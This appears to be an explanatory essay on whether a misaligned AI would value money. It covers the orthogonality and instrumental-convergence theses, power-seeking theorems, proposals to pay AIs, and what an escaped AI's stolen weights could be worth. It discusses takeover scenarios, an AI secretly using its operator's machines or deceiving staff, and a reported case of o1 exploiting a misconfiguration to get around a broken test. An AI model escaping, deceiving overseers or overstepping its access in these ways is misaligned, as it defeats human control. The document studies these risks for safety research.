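# Whether a misaligned AI would want money, and what the cost of keeping humans alive says about how it would behave

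## Money, resources and goals

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. No one knows what such a system would do if it surpassed people in most skills, so writers on AI risk have tried to work it out by reasoning generally about agents, their goals and their means. They have repeatedly asked whether a misaligned AI would have any use for money, and whether the cost of keeping people alive predicts how it would treat them.

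People ask whether a misaligned AI would want money because, if it did, they could use money to influence its behavior. A company could pay it for honest work and fine it for cheating, much as employers and courts deal with people whose private aims they neither know nor share. Wages and fines would have no effect on an AI that had no use for money. People also ask what it takes to keep humans alive because the food, warmth, land and sunlight humans need cannot be used for anything else. An AI that saw humans only as a drain on resources might not keep them alive.

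### Goals and intelligence

A misaligned AI has the wrong goals, but it can still behave well for a long time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between alignment and control, noting that safety measures might keep an unaligned system in check, although researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable one. Payment would be a similar kind of check. An AI that did its job only for the wage would still be misaligned, however reliable it was, because its cooperation would depend on terms that could change.

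A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Most people want a salary for what it buys, so for them money is an instrumental goal, but for a miser who loves the coins themselves it is a final goal. The distinction matters for AI because an AI with very strange final goals could still have familiar instrumental ones.

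In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after the two axes of a graph, along which a point can move independently. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The stock illustration, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces to a 2003 paper of Bostrom's, is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI could be a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at almost every kind of thinking and planning, and it would put all of that ability to work on paperclips. It would understand that people find the project absurd, and it could probably explain well why the project is wrong.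 Neither would give it a reason to stop, because its goal makes no reference to people. It would be indifferent to them, meaning that it would place no value, positive or negative, on what happens to them.

One reason to think such a mind is possible is David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act and that action also takes a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact there is without its goal changing. Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume's view, however. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Even if there are moral truths that any fully rational being would act on, a system could be superb at planning and still lack some other faculty that full rationality requires. This last reply relies on a narrow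 notion of intelligence, which may not satisfy someone who thinks real intelligence includes wisdom, but the narrow notion is the one that matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

The thesis has limits. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. More important, the thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. It also does not imply that a paperclip maximiser, or anything like one, is likely.

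Most criticism of the orthogonality thesis concerns this gap between what is possible and what is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the strict separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is persuasive as an account of animals. It counts against using the thesis to predict what AIs will be like, but is a much weaker objection to the thesis as a claim about which minds are possible. It also offers limited reassurance, because even if intelligence does come with values, they may not be the ones the developers wanted, and an AI that cared about its own survival above all would be misaligned too.

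*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a different doubt. Some arguments for misalignment imagine a system that carries out a badly worded goal to the letter, with dreadful results. The paper objects that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would understand morality, or plain instructions, so poorly. Defenders of orthogonality can answer that a system might understand what people want without wanting it too. That is correct, but it shows only that a misaligned superintelligence is possible. The paper also grants that goals may carry over imperfectly to new environments, and that a system with misaligned goals may have reason to hide them. A modest conclusion still holds. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* states the orthogonality thesis, training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human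 welfare. Anyone who accepts that has reason to ask what a misaligned AI would want with money, however likely they think it is that someone will build one.

### Money and resources

To make paperclips, an AI needs resources such as steel, electricity, factories and computers to plan the work. Resources here are physical means, including energy, matter, computing hardware, land and labour. Many writers hold that almost any final goal gives an agent some reason to gather resources. The claim that almost any final goal also gives an agent a reason to gather money needs its own argument, because money helps an AI make paperclips only as long as somebody will sell it steel.

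Money is a transferable claim on other people's goods and work, and it has value only while they accept it. *Money in the modern economy*, a Bank of England introduction by McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), describes it as a special kind of IOU that everyone in the economy trusts. They contrast it with assets such as land and machinery, which can produce goods for their owner and are nobody's debt. They point out that because every financial claim is one person's asset and another's debt, all the claims, including money, would cancel if everyone in an economy pooled what they owned and owed. Only the land, houses, machines and gold would remain. Similarly, an AI that came to own everything would have the machines, but its bank balance would be a debt it owed to itself.

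The distinction between money and resources is slightly less clear where people use a useful commodity as money. McLeay and colleagues mention prisoner-of-war camps where even non-smokers accepted cigarettes because they could trade them later. An employer could likewise pay a paperclip maximiser in steel wire. The AI could still use the wire if there were nobody left to trade with, but it would have no use for pounds.

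Economists usually define money by its functions as a medium of exchange, a store of value and a unit of account. Each function depends on other parties.

People hold money as a medium of exchange because they plan to swap it for something else. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has no use for it, since he eats what he gathers and hunts. When Friday arrives, the two can trade berries for fish and still need no money. Money becomes useful when many people want different things at different times, but only if others will accept it. In a modern economy, that acceptance depends on a lot of infrastructure. Nathanaël Benjamin (2026), in *It’s all about the role of money*, a speech on the Bank of England's work, lists deposits that people can draw on when they need them, quick and reliable payment systems, and markets that keep working under stress.

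A store of value keeps its worth over time. Steel does this crudely because it lasts, but money does it only if people will still accept it later on roughly the same terms. Sometimes they don't. Something that cost one German mark in 1918 would have cost over 300 billion marks in 1923, and some Germans turned to other currencies. Benjamin ties this function to low and stable inflation, bank regulation and deposit insurance. An agent that saves money therefore depends on the future conduct of many other people.

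The unit of account is the measure in which people state prices, wages and debts. For a unit to be used in prices and contracts, others must quote and settle in it, and somebody has to ensure that a pound in a bank account is worth the same as a pound coin and that a completed payment stays completed. A solitary agent could compare its plans in any unit it liked, but that unit would be only a number in its own calculations, and no one would owe the agent anything.

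Money usually depends on institutions, though these can be simpler than central banks. Medieval merchants paid with one another's IOUs and cancelled them out at periodic fairs, and the cigarette economy had no central bank either. Every form of money needs someone who will accept it. An AI that earned money today would depend heavily on institutions. McLeay and colleagues report that in 2013 bank deposits made up 97 per cent of the money held by the British public. Most money is therefore an entry in a bank's records, usable only while the bank honours it and a court would make the bank do so.

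### Who else is there

How useful money is to an AI depends on who else is around and what they can offer or threaten. The most important factor is whether the AI is self-sufficient, meaning that it can run, repair and expand its own hardware and energy supply without human help. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test of this in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She asked whether AIs could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to operate robots that maintain the power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up the buildings to house them. Cotra says that today's systems plainly could not do this.

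An AI that fails the test needs people. Its electricity, chips and repairs come from workers and firms that expect payment, so money is as useful to it as to anyone else. But it could also lie, steal or threaten to get what it needs, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could achieve a takeover while they still relied on humans for key physical tasks. A takeover here means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power by means other than making deals with humans and honoring them. Dependence on people gives an AI a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but it doesn't by itself give the AI a reason to trade with them fairly.

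A self-sufficient AI may face rival AIs of comparable strength that hold land, power stations or inventions it wants and can make stealing them difficult or risky. Something like money could then be useful among the AIs, even if no humans took part. Bostrom notes that such competition also changes an agent's reasons for expanding, for instance when others have already claimed everything within reach. He concedes that nobody fully understands these strategic considerations.

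A misaligned AI may instead become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a superintelligence that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can therefore settle the world's affairs by itself. Humans might still exist under a singleton, and might even use money among themselves, but the singleton would not need them to accept anything, so it would have no more use for money than Crusoe had alone on his island.

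The paperclip maximiser has the same final goal in all these circumstances, but it might behave like a model employee in one and try to seize power in another. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates with humanity because cooperation serves its goal would turn on humanity as soon as it expected to do better by doing so. An AI's good conduct while it needs people is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needs them.

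Forecasts of when AI could do without humans differ by decades, as an interview with Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), shows. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics and self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he allows a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never arrives. He stresses the dexterity of human hands, the cost of repairing robots and the know-how that workers in chip factories have never written down. Cotra expects general improvements in machine learning to overcome much of this, and thinks chip makers will have strong commercial reasons to automate. Neither has a settled trend to extrapolate from. The transition could also be gradual, since an AI might direct human workers through cameras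 and earpieces long before it could replace them all. Cotra suggested that a few thousand such workers might be enough, while Lee's guesses ran from millions to hundreds of millions.

### Two arguments from cost

Once an AI can do without human labour, it no longer needs to keep people alive for their work, but keeping them alive would still use resources. Some writers argue that an AI indifferent to humans would therefore remove them, since it would gain nothing by using resources on them. Others argue that a superintelligence would spare them because keeping them alive would take almost none of its resources.

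Both arguments appear at the start of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. He is replying to the claim, common among advocates of rapid AI development, that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He accepts that the Earth's sunlight would be less than a billionth of the energy available to such an AI, but denies that this would save anyone. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether an AI that does not care about humans would give up even a small amount of energy to keep them alive.

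## Which goals would make money or a payment worth having

Paying an AI to behave well works only if the payment gets it more of what it wants than cheating or any other option would. The AI must therefore have a use for resources and be able to turn money into them. Writers on AI risk have argued mostly about whether an AI would have any use for resources.

### From goals to resources

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal, such as playing chess, could still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on his website Self-Aware Systems, he extended the argument to money. A chess robot would want more computing power to run its algorithms and more money to buy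 chess books and tutoring. It would want both early, so that it could use them for longer and get them before its rivals did. Omohundro concluded that the robot's love of chess would give it a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

Bostrom made the general claim in 2012, calling it the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of getting what it finally wants across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes acquiring resources, surviving, improving itself and preserving its final goals. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, has a reason to keep wanting them, because it will make fewer if it stops.

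In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that an agent may find a resource useful and still refuse to do what it takes to get it, because it has other goals too. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Thorstad also distinguishes wanting some of a thing from wanting it without limit. He hopes for his salary every month, but few people would commit serious crimes to add to theirs, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he thinks the leading arguments do not show this.

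Thorstad's objection doesn't weaken the idea of paying AIs, and may even support it. An employer needs an AI that, like Thorstad, wants some money but would not rob a bank to get more.

The thesis also depends on what it means to promote a goal, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of this. If anything that makes success more likely promotes a goal, then finding a penny promotes most goals, but the effect is too small to help predict what anyone will do.

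### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the informal argument with a theorem. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The reward function, which specifies the reward for each state, represents the agent's final goal. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values a reward next period relative to the same reward now. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most discounted reward possible.

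A smaller example than theirs shows how the proof works. An agent in a corridor can turn left and shut down for good, or turn right and settle in either room A or room B. Nobody knows what it wants, but the three outcomes have rewards of 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms has it in the other four, so a patient agent should turn right in those four. Any three different numbers would give the same result, because it depends only on there being two rooms and one way to shut down.

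Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of the futures open to it after another, once someone relabels the states. Then, under certain conditions on the layout of the environment, take any reward function and swap its rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many of the resulting functions favour the action with more futures as favour the other. They define the power of a state s, with discount factor γ, as

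power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over possible reward functions, of (the best value attainable from s − the reward for being in s now).

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either has power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Designers usually model shutdown as one state with no exit, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

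Turner and colleagues mention money only to illustrate their idea of power, with the saying that money is power. Their theorem is about keeping options open. They conjecture that very patient agents, with discount factors close to 1, would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. Their results cover optimal policies in finite models, which few real systems resemble. However, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that later theorems extend the results to some less-than-optimal policies and to agents that learn goals of their own.

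Thorstad doubts that we can predict anything by counting reward functions. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a big network of states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is the agent's best option under most reward functions. Treating this as a forecast would mean that we can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. Replying that a clever agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep means giving up the counting argument, which was the reason for expecting the agent to resist an ordinary shutdown.

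He makes the same point about himself. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the numbers, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of swaps that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. This is a good objection to using the theorem to predict what trained systems will want. It is less persuasive to people who think training leaves an AI's goals close to arbitrary, and the theorem doesn't show whether they are right.

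In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumed arbitrary goals and still found little support for a drive to acquire resources. He gave an imaginary agent random desires, so that it was no more likely to prefer one possible world than any other. Such an agent is equally likely to favour either of any two actions, since it is as likely to want to be poor as to want to be rich. In more complicated choices, it is more likely to favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. Gallow found no tendency towards any of the other means on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources.

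Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the thesis. He compares situations by the probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent could bring about from each. If one situation offers every distribution that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it widens the range in every direction, practically any agent that has preferences will choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power could widen an agent's range in this way, though he admits that treating them as useful for every end takes a good deal of idealisation.

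Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and he proves that for such choices no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it favour one outcome, giving that one a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest should rule out the one it dreads, because it is then certain to be content, whereas the other option gives it only an 11/12 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome should favour that one, which raises its chance of getting it from 1/9 to 1/4. If these agents had money, the first might spend it on insurance and the second on lottery tickets.

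The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, which nearly every goal would make attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about AIs with a good chance of gaining such power than about AIs in a crowded world where seeking power is risky. This is a problem for payment, because an AI close to absolute power would need a wage least.

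### From resources to money

These arguments are about resources, and an AI that wants resources does not necessarily want money. Money is useful to it only if somebody will sell it what it needs, and if buying suits it better than making the thing itself, stealing it or going without. The chess robot can buy computing power or break into somebody's machines, so its use for money depends on how secure those machines are. It would have more reason to pay for a tutor's lessons, which are harder to steal.

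An AI can also want money without wanting a wage. Omohundro's robot, for example, wants money and robs a bank to get it. A wage would attract the robot only if honest work were a better way to get money, given the chance of getting caught and any other goals it has. So an employer needs to know how good the AI's alternatives are and how much of any resource would be enough for it.

### How large a payment would be enough

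Suppose an AI can either take a sure payment or try to seize all available resources, R. The attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and if it fails the AI gets nothing. If the AI maximises expected value, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, it will take the payment if the payment is worth more to it than 1 per cent of the value it places on R.

If value is linear in resources, so that twice as much is twice as good, the AI needs a payment of 1 per cent of R. If value is the square root of resources, each extra unit matters less than the one before. The payment x must then satisfy √x = 0.01 × √R, so x is 0.0001 × R, or 0.01 per cent of R. If the AI has a capped preference, it needs only the amount k that satisfies that preference completely. An attempt to seize everything would probably fail, and even success would give the AI nothing more that it wanted.

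The payment that would make the AI indifferent between the two options rises with its chance of winning. The table gives this payment, assuming the capped AI's value rises linearly up to k and then stays flat.

| Chance that the seizure succeeds | Linear value | Square-root value | Preference capped at k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% of R | 0.01% of R | 1% of k |
| 10% | 10% of R | 1% of R | 10% of k |
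| 50% | 50% of R | 25% of R | 50% of k |
| 90% | 90% of R | 81% of R | 90% of k |

Even a hundredth of a per cent of R may be more than humanity could pay, because R may be enormous. According to figures in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on the Sun, the Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If R is the Sun's whole output, then 0.01 per cent of R is roughly 220,000 times the light that reaches the Earth. Humanity could not pay that, so for practical purposes the square-root AI would be as hard to buy off as the linear one. For humanity to afford the payment, the AI's value would have to level off much faster. If value were the logarithm of one plus the number of units the AI owned, and R were a billion billion units, a payment of about half a unit would be enough.

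The example assumes that the AI forfeits the payment if it tries to seize everything. If it could plot without risking the payment, it would have no reason to stop, whatever the shape of its preferences.

An impatient AI would accept a smaller payment if a takeover would be slow. Suppose the linear AI could be paid today, while a takeover would yield nothing for twenty years. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the AI would settle for about 0.12 per cent of R instead of 1 per cent. With a factor of 0.5, it would settle for about a hundred-millionth of R. But an impatient AI also cares little about wages that arrive in twenty years, so its employer would have to pay promptly. Impatience also does little to lower the price if the AI expects a takeover to succeed within a week.

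A goal may also end when its task is done. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead, and points out that survival helps a coffee-fetching AI only until it has fetched the coffee. Such an AI would want enough money to buy the coffee, but no savings for later. The paper presents goals with a broad scope as a greater concern, because they give an AI reasons to gather resources over much longer periods. But even an AI that cares only whether the coffee arrives might want some extra resources, such as a spare kettle and a second robot in case the first ones fail.

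### Whether at least one want would be unbounded

A modest payment is therefore enough for an AI whose wants are capped, level off very quickly or end with its task. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to think that at least one superintelligence would always want more.

Yudkowsky's simplest argument is that companies will keep selecting AIs for tenacity. There is money in AIs that can cure cancer, and he doesn't believe an easygoing mind could do it. If OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI lost interest, Meta or some other company would carry on.

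Yudkowsky offers OpenAI's model o1 as an early sign. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a fault in the test stopped the program from starting. The model scanned the network and found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the software that controlled the test. After failing to repair the program, it started a new copy with an instruction to print the string. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that reached correct answers to hard questions. Yudkowsky thinks such training teaches a model to notice errors, back up and try another way, and that these habits got o1 past the broken test. He compares o1 to the chess program Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn though it has no feelings about pawns. A version that played as well but let its opponent have a pawn or two would be no simpler to build.

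These are good examples of tenacity but weaker evidence of unbounded wants, because how hard a system works at a goal is separate from how much the goal covers. Stockfish plays hard for every pawn but does nothing outside the game. The o1 model used an unwelcome method, but only to get a single string of text. An AI like that might do alarming things to finish a job and still be cheap to pay. Yudkowsky can answer that the jobs are getting bigger. Companies advertise that their AIs will cure ageing, and a system that cared about nothing beyond the next hour would probably be bad at that.

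Thorstad is more optimistic about training. He expects systems to learn badly wrong goals less often as they train on a broader range of situations, and notes that the known examples come mostly from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. He also gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a version of the cancer case and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons, but a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do with real power. Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to treating easygoing people as evidence, since nobody has ever offered them the universe.

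His more technical argument is that a lazy AI, one that aims only at a good enough result, may not stay lazy. It could meet its aim by building a successor that maximises, or by rewriting itself as a maximiser, just as a very lazy person might find it easiest to build tireless servants. This shows only that a lazy AI might do so. There are many other ways to get a good enough result, and this one is dangerous for an AI that already has what it wants, because the successor might not share its goals. An AI with a secure income of k would have good reason not to take that risk. But if it were indifferent among all plans that cleared its threshold, nothing in its goal would steer it away from the disastrous ones.

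Yudkowsky also expects training to produce a jumble of perhaps a hundred wants. He thinks a want that covers the whole world is simpler than one limited in space, time and effort, so at least one of the hundred will probably have no limits. The AI could then always satisfy that want slightly better by using a little more energy, which would be enough reason to enclose the Sun. He only outlines this argument, and whether training favours that kind of simplicity is an open empirical question.

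Even if Yudkowsky is right, an AI with one unbounded want might still prefer a payment while it is weak. Suppose that satisfying all its capped wants is worth 1 to the AI, and that owning everything would add a further w. A payment of k secures the 1, while an attempt at seizure that succeeds with probability p is worth p × (1 + w). At a 1 per cent chance of success, the AI prefers the payment unless w is above 99, which means the unbounded want matters about a hundred times as much as all the others together. That threshold falls to 1 at a 50 per cent chance of success, and to about 0.11 at 90 per cent. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger for a superintelligence that expects to win than for an AI that expects to lose.

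### Paying AIs to cooperate

Several researchers have looked into paying AIs that are still weak enough to have something to gain. In 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris wrote about making deals with AIs, as did Lukas Finnveden. That year, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish also ran an experiment in which they offered compensation to Claude, Anthropic's model. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to work out what to pay.

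The essay uses hunger as an analogy for wants that developers did not intend but can easily satisfy. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so most societies try to make sure people can eat without doing either. An AI might similarly want a high score from whatever grades its work. Developers can give it one at almost no expense, and if they refuse, the AI has a reason to get the score by deception. Some models have also shown what may be a preference for staying in service or for continuing to write publicly on a blog.

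To find the right payment, developers take a typical task and choose a neutral outcome, such as no pay, for an AI they catch cheating. They then find a payment that the AI considers about as good as a 99 per cent chance of getting what it wants most among the things that are cheap to provide, and a 1 per cent chance of the neutral outcome. They repeat this over many tasks. When they put the AI to work, they give it the payment every time unless they have caught it undermining them, and perhaps add a bonus for good results. If all its unintended wants are cheap to satisfy, it should attempt a takeover only when it is more than 99 per cent confident of success.

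That figure holds only if the AI is sure that the developers will pay. According to Redwood Research, the threshold is 99 per cent multiplied by the AI's confidence in the promise. An AI that thinks the promise has a 90 per cent chance of being kept would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above about 89 per cent. At even odds, the threshold falls to about 50 per cent. In the earlier example, where the AI has a 1 per cent chance of seizing everything, developers could make up for distrust by offering more. If the AI gave their promise even odds, the offer needed would double to 2 per cent of R for the linear AI and quadruple to 0.04 per cent for the square-root AI. But once they have offered a capped AI its k, a larger offer adds nothing, and they can improve the deal only by making their promise more believable.

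An AI has good reasons to doubt that it would be paid. Its developers control its training and much of what it sees, so they could have planted its memory of past payments. It may suspect that the offer is part of a test and that nobody intends to honour it. It may also expect them to stop paying once they no longer need its trust. The essay therefore urges developers to keep their promises, even in experiments, and to set up arrangements that make those promises harder to break.

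Its author also tried the idea informally on Claude Opus 4.6, after showing the model a draft of the essay. For answering a question about the Stamp Act of 1765, Claude could have $50 go to a charity of its choice, plus $5 for a good answer, or take a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one conversation it chose the charity, while doubting that it had stable preferences, and in the other it declined to choose. The author made the donation. Two conversations are very weak evidence, especially as the sure option in one of them was, by mistake, at least as good as the gamble. Claude may not have wanted any cheap thing for itself, or it may have thought that admitting to such a want would look bad. The author suspects that its reasoning shows some sign of the second explanation.

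Paying for an AI's cheap wants could also backfire. If nine-tenths of its unintended motivation is cheap to satisfy and one-tenth is ambitious, satisfying the nine-tenths leaves the ambitious part to drive its behavior, though the AI would still have a payment to lose. An AI whose wants are met might also work less hard, for instance by giving up on a program after its tenth failed test. Redwood Research is most hopeful about AIs that mostly want to help but have also come to want high scores. If guaranteed a high score, these AIs might put more honest effort into research that humans find hard to check. Redwood doesn't expect payment to restrain a vastly superhuman AI that is still misaligned.

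Finally, the AI has to be able to use what it gets. An AI that wants high scores has no use for pounds, but developers can give it high scores immediately. An AI that wants the company to store its weights, the numbers that make up the model, forever must rely on people it may never deal with again. Developers also can't run repeated honest trials of that reward, because in the end they will either keep the weights or delete them. If they pay in money, the AI needs an account or a trustworthy agent, permission to spend, someone willing to sell it what it wants, and enough time before the company retires it. Claude, for example, relied on a person to send its $55 to a charity. An AI whose goal ends with the task would have to spend its money before finishing the task. Other writers have proposed giving AIs legal rights so that they could pursue their goals through trade. Redwood Research prefers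 its own scheme partly because it requires only small changes by the developer, and under that scheme the AI doesn't need to own anything.

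## What money buys while an AI depends on people

An AI would want money to buy chips, electricity, repairs and other things that people sell. Economists call this kind of demand, where something is wanted for the sake of something else, derived demand. But the AI can get many of those things without paying, so how much money it wants depends on what it can't get for free.

Suppose an AI needs 1,000 hours of computing for a project of its own, and an hour costs $2 to rent. If its operator, the company or person running it, lets it have 900 of those hours, it needs $200. If the operator refuses, it needs $2,000. If it can use the operator's machines without anyone noticing, it needs nothing. For each good, then,

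money wanted = price × (amount needed − amount available without paying),

or zero if the AI can get everything it needs for free. Its total demand is the sum over all the goods that people will sell it, plus any reserve it keeps for emergencies.

### What an AI would buy

An AI can rent computing power in a cloud provider's data centres. Most AIs don't need to, because their operator supplies the computing, but the operator also decides what it is used for and can switch it off. An AI with a project its operator would not approve must therefore find money to rent machines elsewhere or misuse the ones it runs on. Electricity usually comes with the computing, whether the AI rents a server or steals the use of one. Only an AI with its own data centre would have to buy electricity separately, and it would struggle to steal much, because a large unexplained load on the grid attracts attention.

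Repairs and other human labour are harder to get for nothing. The technicians who replace failed parts in a data centre work for its owner and needn't know whose program a machine is running, so an AI benefits from their work as long as somebody pays the owner. Elsewhere it would have to find its own workers and hire them, threaten them or persuade them to help for free. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that larger models are better at shifting people's political views in conversation, and that training a model specifically to persuade helps more than making it larger. But changing someone's mind about a policy is much easier than getting a year's unpaid work out of them, and most workers would want wages.

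An AI also needs legal cover, because landlords, banks and suppliers want a customer whom a court will recognise. AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, can already set up businesses, draft contracts and exchange funds, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). But a bank wants to know who its customer is, however much money that customer has. The AI could use its operator's accounts, forge an identity or find a person to act for it, probably for a fee. It needs one of these before it can keep money in a bank. It could hold cryptocurrency without a bank, but it would then have to find sellers who accept it.

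Money is still useful alongside these substitutes because an AI can spend it on whatever is for sale, while a stolen password opens one system and a friendly engineer knows one trade. If governments made chip makers check every large buyer, though, an AI that had escaped its developer's control might have plenty of money and still be unable to buy chips.

### How rich a rogue AI could be

An escaped AI would have very little money compared with its developer, but Xu and Shulman (2021) argue in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* that this comparison leaves out its most valuable asset, the intellectual property in the AI itself. In their story, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha has between a hundred and a million times as many resources as the escaped copy. Unlike Alpha, the copy doesn't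 have to spend money on keeping Alice safe and obedient, but that expense would have to be very large for the copy to catch up through ordinary growth.

Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million of their own, one ten-thousandth of what the fund has. They estimate that even if the employee's money grew twice as fast, catching up would take 13 years. This is correct if the employee's wealth doubles relative to the fund's every year, because thirteen doublings multiply it by about 8,000. But "twice as fast" could also mean that the fund earns 5 per cent a year and the employee 10 per cent. The employee's wealth relative to the fund's then grows by a factor of only 1.10/1.05 each year, and catching up takes about 198 years, so growing a small stake is an even worse plan than their figure implies.

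However, the employee knows how the fund trades, and much of the fund's value lies in its ability to beat the market. Xu and Shulman think the employee may therefore leave with knowledge worth closer to 10 per cent of the fund's wealth than to the 0.01 per cent the employee holds in cash. Ten per cent would be $100 billion, and the employee could sell some of that knowledge to rival funds. Alice is even better placed, because its weights are the product that Alpha sells.

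Xu and Shulman then estimate what a competitor called Beta would pay for a copy of those weights. They assume that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times what Alice cost to train, that competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits, and that Beta wins between 10 and 50 per cent of the market. The lowest value is then

$1 trillion × 0.5 × 0.1 = $50 billion,

and the highest is

$3 trillion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $750 billion.

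Xu and Shulman give $1.5 trillion as the upper figure, apparently because they did not apply the halving to it. Even the lowest figure is a huge sum for a program that has no bank account.

Beta might offer far less. Serving one more software customer costs little, so two companies selling the same model could undercut each other until hardly any profit was left. Xu and Shulman also mention that Alpha could take legal action and that customers might distrust a rogue AI. Alice would have trouble enforcing the contract, since Beta would have little reason to keep paying once it had the weights. But Beta might offer more if it were in a country where Alpha cannot sell, or if it owned robots and chip factories that made Alice more useful.

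Their case for a large market depends on investors seeing advanced AI coming. They quote AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who reasons that if someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it. Investors would therefore bid up the price of researchers and hardware until a powerful model returned perhaps three times its cost, but not thirty. By then, the market for such models would be a moderate share of the world's wealth, and a rogue copy would be worth a good part of that market. If investors were slower to see advanced AI coming, Alice might not find a buyer willing to pay so much.

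Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, doubted that resources were the right measure. An AI that could deceive Alpha's staff might use Alpha's money and servers while Alpha still officially owned them. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, agreed, and pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires that had far more resources than they did. This is a good reason not to measure an AI's power by its bank balance. Money matters most to an AI that cannot yet fool or overpower the people it depends on. Unless such an AI has weights to sell, it has to earn money in a more ordinary way.

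### How well AI systems earn and manage money

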